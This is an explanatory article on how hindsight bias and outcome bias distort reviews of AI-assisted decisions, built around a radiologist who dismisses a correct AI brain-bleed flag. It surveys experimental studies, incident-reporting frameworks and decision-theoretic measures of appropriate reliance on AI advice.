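# Investigating AI-assisted decision failures without hindsight and outcome bias

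## What are hindsight bias and outcome bias, and what is an AI-assisted decision failure?

When a decision ends badly, a hospital, court or employer often reviews it. The reviewers know the outcome, which the person who made the decision did not. Psychologists have described two ways this knowledge distorts the reviewers' judgment. Hindsight bias makes the bad outcome seem more predictable than it was, and outcome bias makes the decision seem worse than it was. Both now affect reviews of AI-assisted decisions, a newer kind of case in which a person sees an AI's output and can follow or override it.

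Suppose a 50-year-old comes to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The cause could be a clot in the brain or a bleed. The drug t-PA dissolves clots but can do terrible damage to someone who is bleeding, so the doctors order a CT scan to look for blood. An AI system flags the scan as abnormal. The radiologist looks at the images with the flag in view, sees no bleed and reports none, so the patient gets t-PA. But there was a bleed, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage and sues the radiologist.

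Researchers invented this patient for experiments in which members of the public play jurors. The details come from *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint on one of those experiments. The patient is easy to side with because the AI gave the right answer and the radiologist rejected it.

But radiologists regularly dismiss such flags, often with good reason. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who had a tool of this kind. Only 12 thought its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and only 2 trusted it when it contradicted their first impression. Many complained of flags set off by harmless calcium deposits or by streaks and blurring in the image. These are opinions about one product in one practice,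 and they don't measure the tool's actual error rate. But there is reason to expect such complaints, because when few of the scanned patients are bleeding, most flags can be false even if the detector is good.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, a review of a literature that already ran to more than 800 papers, open with a case close to the brain scan. A patient sues because her physician missed a tumour on an X-ray that looks fine to the unaided eye. A second physician, who has a later X-ray on which the tumour is unmistakable, testifies that the first physician should have seen it. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, mention a real lawsuit along these lines. The radiologist's side argued that nobody could have read the image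 correctly without already knowing where the cancer was. The plaintiff won more than $800,000. (That doesn't prove the defence was right about the bias. Perhaps the cancer was there to see.)

Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels, and each could appear in a review of the brain scan. A colleague who glanced at the images that night may misremember having had doubts (memory distortion). A reviewer may come to feel that with those symptoms there had to be a bleed (inevitability). A reviewer who is also a radiologist may become sure that they would have caught it themselves (foreseeability). Foreseeability is probably the most dangerous level for the person under review, since it immediately raises the question of why that person missed the bleed.

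The founding experiment on hindsight bias dates from 1975 and was reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible endings. Some groups also read a sentence stating which ending had happened, and for most of these groups it was false. Whichever ending they read, they rated it as more probable, on average, than did students who had read no ending. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they had not read the ending, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

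The ending also changed which facts people thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers had learned caution after some sharp defeats. Students who believed that the British had won found this highly relevant, while those who believed that the Gurkas had won found it rather irrelevant. Similarly, once a reviewer knows about the bleed, the AI's flag can seem like the most important thing in the file. That night, it was one item among several, from a tool that may well have raised false alarms all week. Fischhoff quotes Wohlstetter: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

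The original experiment is limited evidence on its own. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists three attempts to repeat it, two of which were unsuccessful.

People can learn from a bad outcome without bias. Roese and Vohs draw the line at what the knowledge is used for. A hospital that finds out about the bleed can properly use that knowledge to treat the patient or to change how it handles flags next month. The error is judging the radiologist as if the knowledge had been available on the night of the scan.

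### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is rating the same decision, made on the same information, as worse because it turned out badly. The standard demonstration is Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). A 55-year-old man has a heart condition that stops him working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. People rated the physician's decision lower when the man died, even though their instructions were to evaluate the decision itself and the thinking behind it. Participants who were asked agreed that outcomes should not count, but outcomes still affected their ratings. The first experiment had only 20 students, but a rerun of the heart case in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of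 survey answers from more than 2,000 people, had the same result.

If the raters had to guess the risk, a death might lead them to guess higher, and hindsight bias would then explain the lower grade. Baron and Hershey told everyone the risk was 8%, so the lower grade must have another cause. They take their standard from the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who wrote that a decision is a bet, to be judged by the stakes and the odds.

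Two reviewers of the brain scan case could make different errors. The first learns about the bleed and concludes that it had been quite likely all along, though a day before the diagnosis this reviewer would have put the chance much lower. This is hindsight bias, in which knowing the outcome changes the estimate of how likely it was. The second accepts that the bleed was unlikely but still calls dismissing the flag a poor decision, though this reviewer would have called it sound if the patient had walked out of the hospital. This is outcome bias, in which knowing the outcome changes the judgment of the decision but not the estimate of the odds. One reviewer can show both biases, and each makes the radiologist's decision look worse.

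Baron and Hershey note that outcomes can be fair evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. If the hospital had lost the scan, the discovery of a bleed would be a decent reason to suspect that something had been visible on it. A reviewer who has the scan, the flag and the tool's error record can learn much less from the outcome about what the radiologist had to go on.

Studies like the heart case are vignette experiments, in which people judge a written case whose details researchers vary at random. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one that presented more than 1,300 people with the brain bleed and a missed abnormality in the chest. Some read about a radiologist working without AI, while others read that an AI had or had not found the abnormality. Since the rest of the story stays fixed, a difference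 in verdicts must come from the detail that changed. These experiments are less realistic than trials, because participants read a short text and hear no witnesses, and no real radiologist's career is at stake. Researchers accept this partly because real cases are hard to study. Most malpractice claims settle out of court and out of the public record, and the rest can take years, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* explains.

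### What has failed, exactly?

Here, an AI-assisted decision failure is an AI-assisted decision that led to harm or easily could have. This definition doesn't specify what went wrong, and reviewers tend to conflate three claims: that the AI's output was wrong, that the person used the output unreasonably, and that a reasonable decision turned out badly by chance. In the running example, the AI's output was right, so investigators would be wrong to look for the fault in the software. The brain damage alone doesn't establish whether the radiologist was unreasonable or unlucky. That depends on what the scan showed and how often the tool's flags are correct.

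A wrong output also doesn't always harm the patient. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, imagine two medically identical men, Mark and Brian, whom a decision system wrongly rates as having a very low risk of colon cancer. Mark is a hypochondriac with full insurance and insists on a colonoscopy, which saves his life. Brian can't afford one and develops cancer. The system made the same mistake about both men, but people will remember Brian's case. When Yang and colleagues had 75 people do a memory task with an automated aid, wrong advice reduced people's trust in the aid more if their final answer was also wrong. So outcome bias may affect how people judge the machine as well as its user.

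Crossing what the person did with whether the AI was right gives four cases. Here they are for the brain scan.

| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist followed it | The AI flags a real bleed and the doctors withhold t-PA. The patient may still die of the bleed. | The AI finds nothing, the radiologist agrees, and a bleeding patient gets t-PA. |
| The radiologist overrode it | The AI flags a real bleed, the radiologist dismisses the flag, and the patient gets t-PA. This is the running example. | The AI flags a harmless calcium deposit, the radiologist dismisses the flag, and the patient rightly gets t-PA. The drug may still cause a bleed of its own. |

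Harm can follow in every cell, and a patient can die even when the radiologist and the AI were both right. The radiologist also can't know at the time which column the case belongs to. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates the rate at which people follow correct advice from the rate at which they follow incorrect advice, and separates both from a person's general readiness to accept advice of any quality. A radiologist who simply becomes readier to dismiss flags will avoid more false alarms but also miss more real bleeds, which is different from getting better at telling good flags from bad ones. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also considers what the person thought before seeing the advice, because a radiologist who already agreed with the AI has not really relied on it.

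People who follow a wrong AI output are usually accused of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The tendency seems to be real. In an online experiment with 290 people, Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found that AI recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people required before deciding, and that experts were as susceptible as novices. Overall performance did not change, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the effect. But agreeing with a wrong output does not show that a person checked too little. A radiologist can study a scan for ten minutes and still agree with an AI that is wrong. Insufficient checking can also go unnoticed when the AI is right, because a radiologist who barely looked at the scan but reached the correct diagnosis is unlikely to be accused of anything.

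The cases that reach a reviewer are a skewed sample too. Lehner and Yeo note that a missed cancer routinely sets off a clinical review ("How could you have missed that?"), while hardly anyone investigates a correct diagnosis. In their example, they assume an 80% chance that a review will pick up a miss caused by using the AI, against 1% for a cancer that the AI helped to catch. With these illustrative numbers, the AI more than doubles the value of the clinic's outcomes, from 0.18 to 0.40 on their scale. Yet the clinic ends up slightly worse off than without it, at 0.15, because the few misses that come to light harm the clinic so much.

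Suppose a second doctor checks the scan before anyone gives the t-PA, and spots the bleed. The radiologist's decision is the same, but nobody is harmed. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Whether it must be recorded depends on the definition used. NHS England, which runs England's health service, counts events that could have harmed a patient in its *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* (2022), and Wei and Heim (2025) do the same for AI in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. According to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, the EU AI Act's "serious incident" and the OECD's definition of an AI incident both require actual harm, and no near-miss system for AI is in wide use. The OECD definition also requires that the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI led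 to the harm, so it is debatable whether the running example would qualify even with the brain damage, since the AI worked as it should.

Outcome bias can take effect before a review begins. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) give the example of a driver who parks on a slope without using the handbrake. People judge the driver more harshly if the car rolls into someone. In the paper's vignette experiment on hospital incidents, participants thought it was more important to investigate when the patient had died, even though the events were otherwise identical.

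### What a review is for

People hold incident reviews to learn how to prevent the next incident, to hold someone to account, or to settle whether the injured person should get compensation. Each aim needs something different from the outcome. For learning, knowing about the bleed is useful because it shows that the hospital's way of handling flags can miss one. Compensation decisions require knowing the outcome, because somebody has to establish what the harm was and what caused it. For accountability, knowing the outcome mostly distorts the judgment. Roese and Vohs note that the law in many countries judges defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted, but that in practice hindsight bias routinely affects these judgments.

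Baron and Hershey offer a defence of punishing people according to the results of their decisions. It is usually hard to find out what someone knew, so severe harm is a clue to negligence, and a simple rule may set a clearer precedent for others. This defence is strongest where records are poor.

The harm to a learning review can be less obvious. Henriksen and Kaplan warn in *Hindsight bias, outcome knowledge and adaptive learning* that investigators who start from the outcome risk missing why people's actions made sense at the time. In the brain-scan case, they might never ask why a competent radiologist had stopped taking the flags seriously. Lea and colleagues observe that hospital investigations are meant to find weaknesses in the system but mostly end by recommending reminders, retraining and rewritten policies.

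England has tried to separate the aims of investigation. The 2022 Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) makes learning and improvement the purpose of the health service's own reviews. NHS Futures, a newsletter about the framework, explains that these reviews deliberately leave out blame, liability, preventability and cause of death. But coroners, the officials who hold inquests, have a legal duty to establish how a person died. *PSIRF and the coronial process*, by the law firm Hill Dickinson, explains that coroners relied for years on hospital reports for detailed chronologies and causal findings, which the new reviews don't supply. Mills & Reeve, another law firm, describes an exchange between NHS England and the Chief Coroner over patient safety reports that coroners consider "inadequate". *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, by England's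 safety investigation body, HSSIB, found that coroners' expectations can influence which kind of learning response an organisation chooses after an incident.

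## How much does knowing the outcome change professional judgement?

Knowing the outcome changes professional judgement a lot, at least in experiments. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, gave Dutch emergency doctors and GPs a written account of how a colleague had treated a patient with abdominal pain. Of the doctors who did not learn what became of the patient, 84% rated the care as adequate, compared with 44% of those who learned that the patient had done badly, although both groups had read about the same care. None of these doctors had an AI's output to consider, so the gap reflects only knowledge of the outcome.

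### The founding experiments in numbers

In Fischhoff's experiment on the war between the British and the Gurkas, students who were not told how it ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while students who were told that the British won gave it 57%. Telling students that the Gurkas won raised the average estimate of that outcome from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind across four events, and the estimate rose every time, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Learning that an outcome had happened roughly doubled its estimated odds, and the least likely outcomes gained the most. This is a problem for incident reviews, which mostly deal with unlikely outcomes.

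Telling students to ignore the ending only cut the average rise from 10.8 points to 9.2, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Fischhoff also had students guess how other students, who knew no ending, would answer. A reviewer similarly has to work out how a case looked to somebody who didn't know how it would end. Students who knew an ending still gave it 8.7 points more than students who made the same guess without knowing one.

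Results from later attempts to repeat the work have varied widely. Psychologists often use Cohen's d to compare studies with different scales. It is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The successful replication in FORRT's record, with 890 participants, found a d of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025) repeated one of Fischhoff's experiments with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between people who knew the ending and people who didn't. When they pooled all their comparisons, d was 0.12.

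The average over many studies is a better guide. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect size (d) of 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.42. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. The effect was larger for almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities, than for real events and case histories, so 0.39 may be a bit high for incident reviews.

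In a 2026 study, Hartmut Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. The study, reported in Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, covered 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. If hindsight bias were at work, researchers who had not written down their predictions in advance should have found their results more expected afterwards, but the correlation was practically zero (−.01). However, poster presenters judge their own results, and usually nobody has been hurt, so the study is more a reason to doubt that hindsight bias turns up everywhere than a reason to doubt it in reviews of harm.

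The evidence for outcome bias has held up better. In the first experiment by Baron and Hershey, students rated decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision to do the bypass scored 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. The gap averaged 0.70 across all the matched cases. Each student saw both versions of every case, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

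Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, fixed this problem by showing each participant only one version. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, and the final sample had 692 participants. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when the patient died, an effect size (d) of 1.10. When the patient himself had chosen the operation, d was 0.77. These effects are large for psychology, but they come from a single story about one operation.

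Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked agreed that outcomes should not count. In the replication, only 44 of 705 people took that view, and on average, respondents clearly favoured taking the outcome into account. Some may have misread the question as asking about the operation's possible outcomes. The 44 who said outcomes should not count still showed the bias (d = 0.64). So a hospital can't assume that its reviewers regard judging by results as a mistake, and those who do may still make it.

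In Baron and Hershey's last experiment, students imagined a classmate drawing cards on behalf of both of them, where a red card won each of them $20. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card but is slightly foolish after a red one, because a red card suggests that the unknown deck has more red cards than black. The students judged the classmate by the results. When the classmate won both times, despite the poorer decision to switch after a red card, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate decide for them and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, three became more willing and 12 less.

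### Doctors reviewing colleagues

*Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to a hospital review than experiments in which psychology students play with card decks. Its participants were 62 doctors in Rotterdam who supervise trainee GPs, which includes grading and advising them. Each supervisor read six cases, three that ended well and three that ended badly, with the version of each case assigned at random.

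In one of the cases, a trainee sees a patient who is short of breath, assumes pneumonia, prescribes antibiotics and never considers a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. The case has two versions, identical until the last paragraph. In one the patient recovers, and in the other the patient gets worse because there was a clot. Supervisors gave the trainees an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. Dutch schools and universities use the same scale, with a pass mark of 6, so on average the same work passed after a good outcome and failed after a bad one.

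The supervisors who read the good outcome may have been too lenient in giving 6.26, since the trainee overlooked a plausible diagnosis in both versions. The experiment had no version that left out the outcome, so it cannot show whether 6.26 or 5.25 is closer to the mark supervisors would have given without knowing it.

Supervisors made about 30% more critical points in their written feedback after a bad outcome (2.35 per case against 1.80), while the amount of praise stayed the same. Yet 97% of all their points concerned the trainee's process, such as a question not asked or a test not ordered, and hardly any mentioned the outcome. A reader would have no obvious way of knowing that the outcome had prompted some of the criticism. Writing the feedback didn't make supervisors reconsider their marks, which were practically the same afterwards.

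Plaum and colleagues did include a group who learned no ending, which makes their results easier to interpret. They recruited 191 doctors, mostly emergency physicians, and used four cases that an earlier American study had graded from excellent to poor care. For three of them the ending mattered:

| Case (quality of care as graded beforehand) | Rated adequate after a bad outcome | Rated adequate with no outcome given | Rated adequate after a good outcome |
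|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below average) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the abdominal pain case, learning of a bad outcome lowered doctors' ratings of the care, while learning of a good outcome hardly raised them. In the chest pain case, the good outcome had the larger effect. Nearly all the doctors who weren't told the outcome thought the care was inadequate, but three times as many accepted it when told the patient had turned out fine. A hospital that reviews only cases with bad outcomes would therefore judge some reasonable care too harshly and miss some poor care.

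In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the doctors put the risk of a bad outcome at 7% or 8% whichever ending they had read. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the complication was so rare that everyone recognised it as bad luck. This doesn't fit easily with Fischhoff's finding that learning of an outcome raises its judged probability most when the outcome is unlikely, unless doctors who know the true risk from their work stick to it better than students reading about an obscure war.

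The same doctors also showed hindsight bias. Those who read no ending to the abdominal pain case put the chance of a bad outcome at 15%, and those who read the bad ending put it at 32%. Unlike Baron and Hershey, Plaum and colleagues left their raters to estimate the risk themselves, so some of the drop from 84% to 44% in the table above may have happened because the bad ending made the danger seem greater. This makes little difference to the colleague under review, but it means the 40-point drop does not measure outcome bias alone.

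The severity of the outcome also affects judgement. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which patients had been harmed under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing temporary injuries to permanent ones and permanent injuries to temporary ones. They then asked 112 practising anaesthetists whether the care had been appropriate. All the reviewers knew that something had gone wrong, but according to van Sassen and colleagues' summary, they were more likely to judge the care inadequate when the injury was permanent.

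The anaesthetists had a practical reason to run this test. According to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation report *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, American researchers had been collecting closed malpractice claims since 1985 to find out what causes injuries and how often poor care contributes. Those findings all depended on reviewers' opinions of the care. If reviewers judge care more harshly when the injury is worse, the data will make poor care look like a cause of severe injury even where it wasn't.

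A very small study helps show how reviewers' thinking changes, which is hard to see from numbers. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) held focus groups with doctors in England and Wales, using a case based on a real homicide investigation. The groups first discussed the patient's risk without knowing the outcome. Halfway through, the researchers revealed that the patient had killed himself, that he had killed somebody else, or that nothing had happened. None of the doctors changed the treatment plan they preferred, but they read the case differently. Doctors who learned of a homicide began pointing to passages about danger to others that they had previously passed over. Those who learned of a suicide said they had been too sensitive to the danger to others, and those who learned that nothing had happened viewed the original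 plan much more favourably. These are preliminary results from ten participants, so they illustrate the process but can't establish how common it is.

### Juries and people with money at stake

*Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) is the best-known test of how knowing the outcome affects legal judgement. Some mock jurors decided in advance whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Others learned that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, then decided whether the city had been negligent. Most of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense, but most of the second group found the city negligent for not paying. Roese and Vohs cite this study among several in which hindsight bias made jurors and other legal decision makers more punitive.

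One objection to these studies is that participants had nothing to lose by being careless. *Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019) describes an experiment with real money at stake. One participant worked, and another could punish the worker financially after seeing exactly how much effort the worker had made. Luck also affected the result, and punishments still depended partly on luck, even though the punisher could learn nothing more about effort from the result. Independent third parties with no stake in the result were just as biased, which suggests that bringing in an outsider is not enough to solve the problem.

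Some evidence also comes from real workplaces. Aiyer and colleagues mention a study of basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a defeat, even when the margin was so narrow that it was almost uninformative. They also describe an experiment that sent journal reviewers two versions of a forged manuscript, identical except that one reported a positive result and the other found no effect. Reviewers were more willing to publish the positive one. Peer reviewers are a reasonable stand-in for incident investigators because they are experts whose job is to judge the method.

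### Why it happens

Roese and Vohs trace hindsight bias partly to memory. When people learn how something turned out, they connect the outcome to what they already knew. The facts that fit become easier to recall, and the others harder. In one study Roese and Vohs describe, people read about a date between a man and a woman, and some also read that it ended in rape. A week later, those who knew about the rape misremembered earlier details of the evening in ways that fitted that ending.

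Knowing the outcome also changes how people remember their own forecasts. Fischhoff describes a 1972 experiment in which people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's upcoming visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Up to six months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened.

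This updating is mostly useful, which is why it's so hard to switch off. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a replication study, describes earlier experiments in which people learned facts about some objects and then remembered their previous guesses about other objects of the same kind as more accurate than they were. The same people also got better at estimating objects they had never seen, so the bias came with real learning. A reviewer who has studied a missed bleed will probably read the next scan better, but will find it harder to imagine reading the original scan without that knowledge.

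Hindsight bias comes from people's wish for an explanation as well as from memory. Roese and Vohs report that the more neatly a story connects events to their ending, the stronger the bias. A surprising outcome can make people less sure that they saw it coming, but if they find a satisfying explanation for the surprise, the bias comes back stronger. In the brain scan case, a flag that the radiologist dismissed is a very satisfying explanation. Fischhoff compares explaining a known outcome to solving a maze backwards from the exit, which hides the wrong turns that somebody coming from the entrance could have taken.

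An outcome feels more inevitable when people can easily think of reasons for it. In several experiments that Roese and Vohs review, people asked for two reasons why something had happened showed more hindsight bias than people asked for ten. Two reasons come to mind easily, and people mistake that ease for a sign that the outcome was obvious. Coming up with ten is hard, which makes the outcome seem less obvious.

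Motives matter too, and they probably affect reviewers differently from the people under review. According to Roese and Vohs, people who feel they were in control of a situation that went wrong tend to say nobody could have seen it coming, which protects them from blame. Bystanders tend to say they knew it would happen, which makes them look perceptive. Investigators are bystanders, so when a radiologist insists a bleed was invisible and the investigator insists it was obvious, both may be sincere, and neither account is safe to accept as it stands.

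Part of the effect may also come from how people interpret the question. In one experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who judged an outcome with hindsight rated it 59% likely on average. When the researchers then asked the same people for a judgement from foresight, the average fell to 49%, about the same as for people who had answered from foresight from the start. This result is much more encouraging than Fischhoff's attempt to make students ignore the ending, and suggests people can sometimes recover the foresight view when clearly asked for it.

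None of this fully explains outcome bias, since people mark a decision down after a bad outcome even when they know the exact odds. Baron and Hershey suspected that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. They found some support for this when a physician had made the decision but none when the patient had, and they could not say why. Their participants' comments suggest other causes. Some treated luck as a personal quality and thought a doctor whose patient survived was lucky and therefore worth choosing. Others relied on the rule that bad results come from bad decisions, although they already had all the facts. Aiyer and colleagues found that people who read about a success were more likely to think most others would have made the same choice. In an exploratory analysis, this accounted for about 15% of the effect.

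### From a written case to a real inquiry

Short written cases leave out much of what happens in an inquiry. The doctors in Plaum and colleagues' study needed 20 to 30 minutes for all six cases, whereas an investigation can take months and includes interviews, records and arguments between colleagues. More information might weaken the effect of knowing the outcome. But the effect might also be stronger in a real investigation, because the investigator decides what to look for after learning how the case ended, while participants in an experiment all read the same facts, chosen by the researchers.

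The participants may not be typical either. Plaum and colleagues invited all 767 emergency physicians in the Netherlands, including trainees, and 149 took part. The Rotterdam supervisors were less self-selected, since 62 of the 63 approached agreed, but they all came from one training programme. So the direction of the effect looks solid, but the measured sizes, 40 points or one mark out of ten, are poor predictions of what any particular review board will do.

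Experience doesn't seem to reduce the effect much. The Rotterdam supervisors had been practising for nearly 20 years on average and supervising for almost eight. In the emergency study, two-thirds of the doctors had at least ten years of experience, and years of experience made no difference to their ratings. Other research is more mixed. Roese and Vohs report that an early meta-analysis linked expertise to a smaller hindsight bias, but that Guilbault and colleagues, using more studies and a stricter definition of expertise, found no link. Aiyer and colleagues mention one suggestion that seniority weakens outcome bias, and another that a strong sense of professional identity strengthens it.

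Expertise may also do little to protect reviewers from hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs think that if experts are protected at all, it is because they remember their own earlier judgements more accurately. A reviewer who comes to a case after the harm has no earlier judgement to remember. Long practice may instead build confidence. In an experiment that Roese and Vohs describe, people watched a video about a couple and guessed which partner had been unfaithful. Those who learned that they had guessed right rated themselves as better judges of other people in general. Someone who has reviewed hundreds of cases already knowing the outcome has had many chances to feel right in the same way.

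## How should a decision to follow or override an AI be judged?

Reviewers can't easily forget how a case ended, so they need a standard that doesn't depend on the outcome. For an AI-assisted decision, that means comparing the chance that the AI was right with the chance that the person was, and weighing the harm each kind of mistake would do. Much of the research on how people use AI instead counts following an AI as a mistake whenever the AI turns out to be wrong.

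### Outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish two ways researchers use the phrase "appropriate reliance." Outcome-graded reliance is judged by whether the AI was correct in that case, so accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Strategy-graded reliance is judged by whether following the AI was the better bet, given what the person could know at the time. By this standard, someone who accepts advice from an AI expected to do better than they would has relied on it appropriately, even if the advice is wrong.

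Under outcome grading, the radiologist in the brain scan case under-relied on the AI because there was a bleed. If a harmless calcium deposit had triggered the flag, dismissing it would have counted as appropriate, even if the two scans had looked identical.

Fok and Weld have two objections to grading decisions by their outcomes. First, nobody can grade a decision this way until the result is known, and they ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world just because the treatment went badly. Second, identical decisions can get opposite grades. Suppose two people submit loan applications with the same details, and the AI predicts that both will repay. If only one defaults, then by this standard the lender was right to rely on the AI for one application and wrong for the other. Their clearest example is a person who gets 60% of cases right and has an AI that gets 99.999%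 right. When unsure, that person should follow the AI, but the decision would be graded as wrong on the rare occasion when the AI errs.

Under strategy grading, a reviewer has to decide what information the bet should rest on. The simplest basis is past performance. On that basis, a radiologist who is right about 95% of scans should always prevail over an AI that is right about 90%, and there is little point in having the AI. A person can also consider the features of the case. Experienced photographers trust a camera's automatic exposure most of the time but override it in snow, which they know it handles badly. Or a person can consider what the AI recommended. If an AI hardly ever raises false alarms, it makes sense to accept its alarms and scrutinise its all-clears. Fok and Weld think the AI's explanation rarely adds much unless it lets the person check the answer directly.

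Two reviewers could both use strategy grading and still disagree, because one is considering the tool's average accuracy and the other its record on blurred images. Reviewers therefore need to state which facts they expect the person to have used. A radiologist who thinks the tool is worse than it is will make bad decisions about when to follow it, but if the hospital never told its radiologists the tool's error rates, the fault more likely lies with the hospital.

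### What researchers count as over-reliance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice. Thirteen measured over-reliance, or agreeing with incorrect advice. Researchers disagree about how much the person's first opinion should count, but all the approaches in the review grade the final decision against the correct answer. Under the traditional approach, which ten studies used, someone who was already wrong, received wrong advice and stayed wrong has over-relied on the AI, although the AI may have changed nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* uses a narrower definition, in which the person must first have had the right answer and then dropped it for the AI's wrong one. This shows that the advice made a difference, but it still judges the decision by its outcome, and deferring to a more accurate adviser can be reasonable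 even when the advice turns out to be wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the two standards can diverge. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right about 75% of the listings. The paper defines appropriate reliance as getting the final answer right. It calls following wrong advice "detrimental adherence" and rejecting correct advice "detrimental overriding". Participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%.

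These figures imply that participants were right about 64% of the time. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have been right 75% of the time. Always following the AI was therefore a better strategy than theirs if they knew how accurate it was. Yet it would also have given them the highest possible score for detrimental adherence, at 25% of all trials, compared with their actual score of about 15%.

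Mishra and colleagues had good reason to measure reliance this way, because they were comparing several ways of presenting advice over 3,840 trials, and luck largely evens out over that many. That doesn't happen in a review of a single case. If "the radiologist over-relied on the AI" only means that the radiologist agreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, the finding repeats the outcome as though it were a fault. Because the outcome bias is in the definition, even an unbiased reviewer would reach the same finding by applying it.

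A finding of over-reliance also tends to imply that the AI caused the mistake. Lehner and Yeo separate misses caused by an AI from those that would have happened anyway. In their illustrative figures for cancer screening, clinicians using an AI miss a cancer in 4% of patients, but in three-quarters of those cases they would have missed it without the AI too. Lehner and Yeo expect hindsight bias to hide this, because experts reviewing an AI's error may be wrongly confident that they would never have made it.

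### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure reliance without treating every wrong answer as a fault. They count only the cases in which the person's own answer differs from the AI's, because when the two agree, nobody can tell whose answer the person used. The reliance level is the probability that the person goes with the AI in those cases:

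reliance level = Pr(final decision = AI's answer, given that the AI's answer ≠ the person's own answer)

To decide whether a level of reliance is too high or too low, Guo and colleagues imagine a rational decision maker who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, knows how likely each answer is to be right in a case like this, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. This decision maker's average payoff is the rational benchmark. The baseline is the average payoff from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is higher. The difference between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that combining the person and the AI can add.

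People fall short of the benchmark in two ways. To separate them, Guo and colleagues imagine a second rational decision maker, who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person but can choose in which cases. This decision maker's shortfall from the benchmark is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. The real person usually does worse, and the difference is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

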